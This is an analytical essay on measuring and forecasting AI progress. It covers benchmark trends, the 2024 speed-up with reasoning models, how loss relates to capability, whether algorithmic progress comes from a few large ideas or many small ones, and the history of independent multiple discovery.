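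The error bars on a horizon are wide, particularly for the best models, because few of the tasks take a person many hours and timing people on those tasks is expensive. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 per cent of three-hour tasks, 50 per cent of six-hour tasks and 40 per cent of twelve-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of six hours. If its true success rates were all ten points higher, the horizon would be twelve hours, and if they were ten points lower, it would be three. With 25 tasks, the standard error is ten points, so the plausible range runs from three to twelve hours. That is two doublings, or about a year of progress. A new model that appears to double the record may therefore be on trend or well below it.

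### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI first estimated that, in April 2024, progress on its index sped up by 90 per cent, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures: the index, version 1.1 of METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score based on WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the test.

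A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best predictor on every measure except the WeirdML score. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. If METR's horizon had been doubling every seven months, that slope means a doubling every two and a half to three and a half months, which is much faster than the earlier estimate of a 40 per cent acceleration implies. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well as the two lines, so the researchers don't claim to know the exact growth rate. The choice matters a great deal for forecasting because two lines imply one change, after which the new pace holds, whereas an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that the pace will keep increasing.

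Epoch AI fitted two lines to the index in September 2026, one of them for reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Over the next two years, its steeper slope added another 16 points relative to the old trend, so the initial jump accounted for much less of the change than the faster progress that followed.

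The cause of the change is less clear. Within a few months, companies began using more compute when models answered questions, models began writing out their reasoning, and training relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a good score. The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions. But it has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break might not be visible even if there was one.

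The index and METR's horizon are only partly independent evidence of the acceleration. Both depend heavily on software tasks, and the people who write such tests choose problems that are difficult for current models but not out of reach. If the companies' models got better at the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into tests, both measures would speed up together, whether or not progress on other kinds of work did.

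### The record of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the index. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter listed the previous high as 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the five-point gain equals about 4.3 months of progress. GPT-6 Astra was already tied for first place on 23 October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so at least 17 days of that progress would have been expected by the time Claude Fable 5.2 was released. Subtracting them leaves a discontinuity, in AI Impacts' sense, of less than four months.

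The score is more unusual compared with the trend line than with the last record. Epoch AI's trend line from September predicts 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored six points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Its score was almost at the interval's upper limit, which only one model in twenty should exceed if the trend continues unchanged. This comparison is also inexact, because the index moved to a new statistical model on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a new fit can stretch the scale above 150 even though the two anchor models keep their scores.

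OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week after Anthropic's Fable 5.2, roughly tied its record on the index, according to Zvi's weekly review of AI news, *AI #195*. One high score could be luck, but two from separate companies make a steeper trend somewhat more likely. The date of the record also depended little on Anthropic, because without Fable 5.2 the index would have reached roughly the same level about eight days later, assuming OpenAI would still have released its model on the same day.

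### Sudden abilities under a smooth average

Scores on a single test can rise abruptly even while the index rises steadily. When the index rises 14 points a year, a test with ARC-AGI's slope goes from 20 to 80 per cent in about eleven months, and one with WeirdML's slope takes two and a half years. Scores on each test are near zero or near the maximum most of the time and change quickly in between. The index stays smooth because its tests differ in difficulty, so some are starting to register progress while others are saturating. Mantell and Stewart mention an extreme example from 2026, when the best models went in six months from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. The record on the index rose by about seven points in the same six months, which is its usual pace.

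Researchers debated such cases under the name "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues applied the term to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In their examples, which included arithmetic, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues made their argument about all-or-nothing scoring in reply to such claims, and it applies to any task with several steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, a mistake in any one ruins the result, and a model's accuracy on each step improves by eight percentage points a year.

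| Year | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 74% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 82% | 14% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 98% | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that counting correct steps is the better way to detect progress early. But a customer who needs the whole job done gets little from a model in year 3 and a great deal from one in year 6, so for that customer the jump is real, even though counting steps makes the ability predictable. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. A model that learns to catch and fix its mistakes could improve faster than the table shows.

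The same arithmetic helps explain why METR's horizon grows so regularly. If a model makes an error on a small fraction e of steps, it completes half of all tasks that are about 0.69/e steps long. At an error rate of 1 per cent that is 69 steps, and at half a per cent it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon follows a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Any particular long task still goes from nearly impossible to routine within a few doublings of the horizon.

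Later work found that scoring methods don't explain every sudden improvement. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even when they used continuous metrics. Given this result and the sharp transitions other researchers have seen within single training runs, thresholds of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind are still possible. Models that reached the same loss in different ways gained the ability at about the same point, so forecasters can use loss to predict when a model will gain it, but only after someone has found the threshold. Epoch AI's formula has a similar limit. It can predict when models will pass a test once a few of them have partly succeeded, but it can't estimate the difficulty of a task at which no model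 has yet had any success.

### Loss and useful ability

The smoothness of scaling laws does not necessarily carry over to what models can do, because a model's abilities are only loosely connected to its loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains why in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to a proposal that companies use loss to limit the pace of development. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss at the end of this stage helps to forecast how strong the model will be at that point, but it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

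Kaplan's comparisons, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show that models with almost the same loss can differ widely in measured capability. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the three OpenAI models, 0.876, but scored 137, 12 points below o3.

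OpenAI's figures extend the comparison over a longer period. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, followed by a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On the Epoch index, GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4. If he is right, nearly all of that gain must have come from later stages of training and from letting models reason at length. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect the comparison, and it measured the loss on only a small amount of text. But Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models show the same separation between loss and ability.

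Researchers have forecast some test scores from the loss with fair success, so Yudkowsky went too far when he commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He was right about the abilities people care most about, and a high score on the index doesn't show whether a model has them either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

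The loss figures also show that the sources of progress changed while the records on the index followed one straight line, from September 2024 to June 2026. During the first part of that period, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, and most of the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. From February 2026 pretraining was improving again, adding to those sources or partly replacing them.

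Very different processes can produce the same smooth index. Suppose one method adds 14 points in the first year and is then exhausted, and a second method, which a single team discovered just in time, adds 14 points in the next. A hundred small improvements that added the same 28 points at an even pace would produce an identical graph. In the first case, without the second method, the index might have stopped rising, or companies might have moved their money and staff to a third method that was almost as good.

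You can't tell from the size of a jump how much the people behind it mattered, either. The second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866, amounted to more than 1,300 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message. Any working cable would have produced a jump of about that size, whoever laid it. But Grace thinks one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought the date forward by years. He seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in a good deal of his own money, and kept founding companies and raising funds after others had lost interest. Finding out whether progress in AI has depended on anyone in that way requires looking at the individual methods and at who else was working on them.

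## Whether algorithmic progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones

To compare how much individual methods mattered, researchers need a common unit for improvements as different as a new network design and a better training schedule. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method takes 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 100, the gain is 3.

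A method may save more compute at one scale than at another, but most estimates treat this gain as a fixed number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead define it as a function of compute. If the new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the loss that the old method reaches with compute C, the gain at that scale is f(C). An improvement is scale-independent if f is constant, which makes the new method's line parallel to the old one on a logarithmic graph of loss against compute. If f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent. In the most important cases f grows with C, so the new line is steeper, and a company gains more from the same idea each time it trains a larger model.

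### An estimate from published models

Most later work uses or disputes a figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and recorded each one's size, training data and loss on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law in which a given model size and a given amount of data become worth more every year:

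L = A / (N·e^(aY))^α + B / (D·e^(bY))^β

Here N is the number of weights, D the amount of training text and Y the year. The rates a and b measure how fast better methods make weights and data more effective, while α and β measure the returns to using more of each. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

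Extrapolating that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the usual figure of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though Ho and colleagues point out that their data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They estimate the gain from the Transformer at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate, but only about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale. If this estimate is right, most of the progress came from other ideas.

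The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. But laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this could greatly distort the estimate. If laboratories with better methods use less data, because they can compete without it, data will seem to help less than it does, and the fit will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If they use more data, the fit will attribute too little. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of improvement was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 93 per cent in the first case and 16.5 per cent in the second.

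Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the real estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if β is too low, the rate could be nine times too fast. If the same error applied to the overall rate, compute needs would have halved every six years instead of every eight months. But Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, so the error may be smaller.

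More data of the same kind may not resolve this, because companies adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, making their effects hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used newer models and a broader measure of capability, but had too few starting models of different sizes to test whether gains depend on scale. Experiments can separate these effects because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute.

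### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights. An ablation removes one improvement from a model to measure how much worse the model gets. A newer activation function, the rule by which a unit turns its input into an output, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a better algorithm for adjusting the weights gave 1.67-fold. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps signals within a steady range. Changing how the size of the weight adjustments varies during training made less than 5 per cent difference.

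Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. The researchers also built a "retro" Transformer with four of its parts changed back to older versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads a text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers' explanation is that the parts of each model suit one another. An old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in the model it came from, so testing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the discrepancy depends on the method of comparison. When individual training runs are compared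 instead of fitted lines, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, which is much closer to the prediction.

Adding other studies' estimates for improvements that were hard to test, including better data, raises the total to about 76-fold at this small scale. That is about 1/290 of 22,000.

To see whether scale explained the difference, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, none with more than 29 million weights. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, they found that loss fell with compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer. When a Transformer gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much to match the improvement. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, so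 the improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed how quickly loss falls with compute.

The second scale-dependent change corrected a rule of thumb for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers who trained a model named Chinchilla found that the two should grow at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the mistake mattered little when people first made it, because the correction gives only about a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The gain rises to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the largest training budget of 2023, and to about 46-fold at 10^25.

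The following totals extend their results to the 2023 budget. The shares are of the logarithm of the gain, because efficiency gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Scale-independent improvements together | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

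Two changes thus account for 88 per cent of the log gains that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. That share has barely changed between versions of the work, although the total gain has fallen by half. Their conference abstract gives a total of 6,930-fold and a share of close to 90 per cent, and an earlier summary gives a share of 91 per cent at a larger budget.

The new total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The real gap is probably larger, because Ho and colleagues' figure covers nine years and Gundlach and colleagues' covers eleven, from 2012 to 2023. Halving the compute needed every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of more than 90,000-fold, or 28 times what the experiments explain. Even if many small ideas made up the whole 6.5-fold gap, the two large changes would still account for 72 per cent of the log gains.

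The total depends on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the fit fixed at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The scale-dependent share stays between about 85 and 91 per cent over that range, so the conclusion about concentration is less sensitive to the extrapolation than the total is.

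The estimate of the Transformer's 352-fold advantage still rests on a single LSTM baseline with one layer. A two-layer version did worse, but the researchers acknowledge that better settings at each size might improve how LSTMs scale, which would shrink that advantage. The field spent years finding good settings for Transformers, and few people have made the same effort for large LSTMs.

### One idea that looks like seven years of progress

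Steven Byrnes, who expects a sudden jump from a new approach to AI, uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to explain how one idea can look like a steady stream of them. In his example, the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM in 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the much larger scale of 2025's models, and nobody invents anything in between. Anyone who measures progress against the LSTM would find a tenfold gain over seven years, or about 39 per cent a year (10^(1/7) ≈ 1.39), even though the methods haven't changed.

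A reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would lead to this mistake, because their data include models of different sizes from different years. If a later model did no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the reader argued, the fit should show no progress. This would work if the data were plentiful and time and compute were less closely correlated. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas whose exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as the formula they chose. Their data are therefore compatible both with many small improvements that shift the line and with a few that tilt it.

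The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with the same design. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against plain Transformers, their advantage is always twofold, so the growth is zero. Both figures are correct, but a company can learn little from the first about whether its researchers will find better methods next year.

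The series in that example uses mixture-of-experts models, which replace part of each layer with many small networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. This lets a model have many more weights without doing much more calculation. The constant twofold gain is an estimate from the literature, and it now looks too low. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over ordinary, or dense, models grows with compute as a power law. Their formula predicted more than a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for one design. They then trained a model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights at a time. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion weights trained on the same text, using about a seventh of the compute.

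That test confirms the size of the gain at one budget, but the evidence that it grows comes from the smaller models. The gain also may not grow in every model of this kind. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and leaves its exponents alone. If the gain does grow, the case for scale-dependent ideas is stronger, because this was the largest of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had treated as scale-independent. There would also be at least three important changes rather than two.

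### Amodei's multipliers and Byrnes's objection

People who run AI companies describe finding useful ideas much more often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Many are small, around 1.2-fold, some are around twofold, and occasionally one is around tenfold. He guessed that together they came to about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold a year his team estimated in 2020. Four 1.2-fold multipliers and one twofold multiplier would be enough to produce a fourfold gain. A tenfold multiplier equals nearly thirteen 1.2-fold ones combined, so even in this account a rare large idea can contribute more than a year of ordinary work.

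Amodei can see his company's unpublished methods, but he doesn't explain how he combined the multipliers. If companies test each idea separately and multiply the results, they may overstate the total, as happened with the ablations.

Byrnes thinks the fourfold figure is far too high, and divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories:

- Changes to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that these have added perhaps tenfold since 2018, about 30 per cent a year.
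- Methods that let a model handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
- Optimisations for particular chips and training set-ups. These take constant work but have a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.
- Better training data, including text that stronger models write for weaker ones.
- Changes that don't amount to efficiency at all, such as training models to reason.

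His charge of double counting concerns the third category. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent. Its engineers then get it back to 60. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see more chips working at the same rate as before. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. Figures that a reader supplied fit this picture. Large training runs used 30 per cent of capacity in 2019, 46 per cent in 2022 and between 38 and 55 per cent in 2024 and 2025, so most of this work only kept utilisation from falling.

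Part of the disagreement comes from how Byrnes reads Amodei's figure. He takes it to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, but Amodei gave fourfold a year as the current rate. If the annual rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold in 2020 to fourfold in 2025, the total for those five years is about 120-fold. That is still well above Byrnes's tenfold, but his estimate has weaknesses too. He says he has never trained a language model, and he roughly doubled or tripled his estimate after readers listed dozens of techniques that the ablations hadn't covered. Gundlach replied that most of these techniques came after 2023, outside the period of the study.

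Byrnes checks his account against the cost of matching GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could train a model that matched it for $73, about 600 times less. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimisation and 8 to data. These multiply to 600, but so would many other combinations, and he presents the split only as plausible.

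Better evidence for small ideas comes from a public competition to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The data and model size stay the same, so an idea can't benefit from growth in scale. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds that efficiency for models like this improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 30-fold in total. Nearly every record in the larger of the competition's two classes beat the previous one by a modest factor, and no entry was clearly a scale-dependent idea like the Transformer.

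The competition also suggests that the ablations missed some gains. For 2019 to 2023, the earlier experiments account for a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, but the competition's average rate implies 6.8-fold. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only on small models or on this test, and one of the competition's founders says that some entries probably won't scale. Gundlach also thinks his team probably overlooked some real innovations.

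### What efficiency figures leave out

Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, which captures little of the benefit of choosing data to make a model good at particular tasks. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains most of the progress people attribute to algorithms. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. They compared scores on ten fairly easy tests because loss isn't comparable between collections. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

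This result may not apply to the largest models. A small model can learn only a little from its training text, so the quality of that text matters more, whereas a large model can also make use of poor text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites work in which filtering data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute, which is scale dependence in the opposite direction. Gundlach adds that OpenAI wasted much of GPT-2's training by repeating the same text many times. Excluding that waste, he estimates that better text gave a two- to fourfold gain. The gains came from larger web crawls and successive ways of filtering them, and neither estimate suggests that a single idea was responsible.

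Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and the links between chips become overloaded. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small test, but a large run would fail without it. Similarly, the original Transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but its memory needs made long texts impractical. Later designs reduced those needs, an improvement that loss per FLOP on short passages doesn't capture.

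Compute-equivalent gain is also undefined if the old method levels off below the new one's performance, because no amount of compute will then make up the difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, comes close to this case. It turned models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and a lower loss alone might never have done so. One can still ask how large a model without RLHF would have to be to score as well on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists an estimate of this kind, in which individual improvements made after pretraining usually had compute-equivalent gains of between five- and thirtyfold.

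The most important recent case is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the early ones brought a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency on science and mathematics tests, equal to more than two years of progress if the training compute needed halves every eight months. This estimate excludes the compute used to answer each question, which is much higher for reasoning models. Forethought considers this method probably the largest single leap in AI performance of the past few years.

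The gain from this kind of training probably depends on scale too, because training can only strengthen successes that occur. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at each problem. If its chance of success is one in 10,000 per attempt, it will solve the problem at least once only 0.6 per cent of the time, and training will have almost nothing to strengthen. If its chance is one in 100, it will succeed at least once 47 per cent of the time. So an idea that is powerful with a strong model would have been nearly worthless with a weak one. Forethought notes that small models level off much lower under this kind of training, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute in the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

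Whether reasoning training counts as one idea is also debatable. It combines reinforcement learning with writing out intermediate steps, both of which were well known before 2024. The discovery was that the combination worked extremely well once models were good enough. The idea had large effects but did not necessarily require a rare insight.

Estimates that include such improvements are much higher and less certain than the older ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, between 2023 and 2025, the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Some of that comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The estimate leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, gives a best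 guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. He finds his own number hard to explain, because it would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs aren't very different. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent ideas together account for most of the gain. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote, while training compute grew little.

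### How a few large ideas can produce a smooth curve

The gain from a scale-dependent idea is a power of compute, so when compute grows by the same factor every year, the gain also grows by a constant factor each year. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and it continues without new ideas for as long as companies keep enlarging their training runs at the same pace and the power law holds.

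*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the level of algorithms. While A is greater than T, better algorithms add nothing, because nobody has enough compute to use them, but capability rises with the square of compute. If T stops growing, better algorithms help only until A catches up with it, and capability then stays at T². The appendix that sets out this formula says that Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the standard model is wrong. This is too strong for an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, but the formula shows why a steady curve might stop if spending on compute did.

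According to Forethought, an earlier version of the experiments put the Transformer's gain at about 91-fold at the compute people used for it in 2017. If so, much of its value was available at once, and progress would have jumped if the whole field had switched on a single day. Ho and colleagues' formula couldn't have shown such a jump because it assumes smooth exponential progress. When they let the rate change at the start of a chosen year, they found markedly faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it, but little difference for other years. Their data are too noisy to show whether the Transformer's effect came all at once or spread gradually.

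Small ideas also make progress smoother. At a fixed scale, they seem to have raised algorithmic efficiency something like 1.6-fold a year, through many changes, few of which helped much alone. At the largest scales, these gains add to the growing returns from the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and mixture-of-experts designs. Total progress can look smooth even though some ideas contribute far more than others.

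For an individual researcher, the differences in size between improvements matter more than the regularity of overall progress. Without a typical 1.2-fold improvement, the field would be two or three months behind. Without the Transformer, it would have been about two years behind on Ho and colleagues' estimate, and would have lost nearly eight of the eleven years of progress up to 2023 on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. But either delay would have occurred only if nobody else had found the Transformer, or something as good, in the meantime.

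## How soon someone else finds the same idea

The question of whether someone else would soon have found the Transformer also applies to earlier discoveries. Since the 1920s, sociologists have studied how often two or more people make the same discovery independently. They call such a discovery a multiple, and one made by only one person a singleton.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 "multiples", discoveries or inventions that more than one person made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. Kevin Kelly retells many such cases in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876, and four observers discovered sunspots in 1611. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that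 all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those with only one known discoverer. Once somebody announces a result, others who were close to it tend to drop the work, so their near-discoveries go unrecorded. Kelly cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who gave up a set of questions after seeing that several authors had started on them.

Merton didn't think this made discoveries inevitable under all conditions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. So nobody knows how many capable people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders paid only one team per problem to avoid duplication, they might remove the duplicated effort that had made discovery so reliable.

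He also argued that exceptional scientists matter because, although others would eventually make all of a genius's discoveries, it would take a considerable number of people to do so. By Kelly's account, the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30 multiples. Without him, physicists might still have found all 30 results, but many could have come later.

### How many ideas have a second discoverer

The psychologist Dean Simonton treated multiple discovery as a matter of chance. Suppose that many ideas are within reach in some period, and that each attracts μ independent discoverers on average. If successes are rare and unrelated, the chance that exactly k people find a given idea follows the Poisson distribution:

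P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases. According to *Convergence*, the numbers of discoveries with two, three or more discoverers followed this pattern.

People who cite multiples as proof of inevitability tend to overlook that the formula also predicts many ideas with one discoverer or none. If μ is 1, nobody finds 37 per cent of the ideas within reach, one person finds another 37 per cent, and two or more people find the remaining 26 per cent. Of the ideas that anyone finds, 58 per cent are singletons. But a researcher who has just found something has only a 37 per cent chance of being its sole discoverer, because each multiple has several discoverers.

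The formula fits the most popular ideas less well. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples in detail. By coincidence, the formula also predicts 264 multiples when 1,000 ideas are within reach and μ is 1, so the two are easy to compare.

| Independent discoverers | Poisson formula | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
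| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

Eleven discoveries with six or more discoverers are far too many for a Poisson model with a single value of μ. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports a similar long tail from more than 40 million journal articles, and concludes that Merton was right about multiples but that the Poisson model is wrong. It counts papers as a multiple if they independently displace the same older reference, which it treats as a sign that they do the same job. Two quite different replacements for the LSTM could therefore count as one discovery. This definition of "the same idea" is loose but useful for AI timelines, because the field needed something that did the Transformer's job, not necessarily the Transformer itself.

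A long tail means the average over all ideas is a poor guide to any particular one. Suppose half of all ideas have a μ of 1.8 and the other half have a μ of 0.2, so the average is still 1. If a discoverer of an idea in the first half had done something else, the chance that somebody else would have found it in the same period would be 83 per cent. For an idea in the second half, the chance would be 18 per cent.

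Lists of independent discoveries can't show how common they are, because people compile the lists by looking for such cases. *How common is independent discovery?*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a study that started from new ideas instead. The researchers looked for new technical terms in evolutionary biology from 2007 onwards and kept the 3,488 that appeared again in a later year. For 197 of these terms, or 5.6 per cent, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy considers 2 to 3 per cent a plausible rate of independent discovery.

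Scientists' own experience suggests a much higher figure. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said three or more times. But a career contains many papers, and if each of 40 papers has a 2.5 per cent chance of a rival, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent, close to the survey's 62. Both results can be right, though neither is precise. Scientists may be too quick to judge that someone else's work was the same as theirs, while a count of terms misses rivals who gave the same idea a different name or never published.

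### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Researchers who want to change what happens, and not just be first, have reason to look for ideas that no one else would find soon. People who have searched for past examples often suggest general relativity and information theory, but both are disputed.

Albert Einstein and David Hilbert arrived at the final equations of general relativity within days of each other in November 1915, but Hilbert was working on a problem that Einstein had set up. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had described gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The near-tie is good evidence that others could have supplied the last step by 1915, but it is little help in estimating how long they would have taken to supply the earlier ones. Some people have suggested that without Einstein, general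 relativity would not have been found until the 1970s, but they base this on little more than hearsay.

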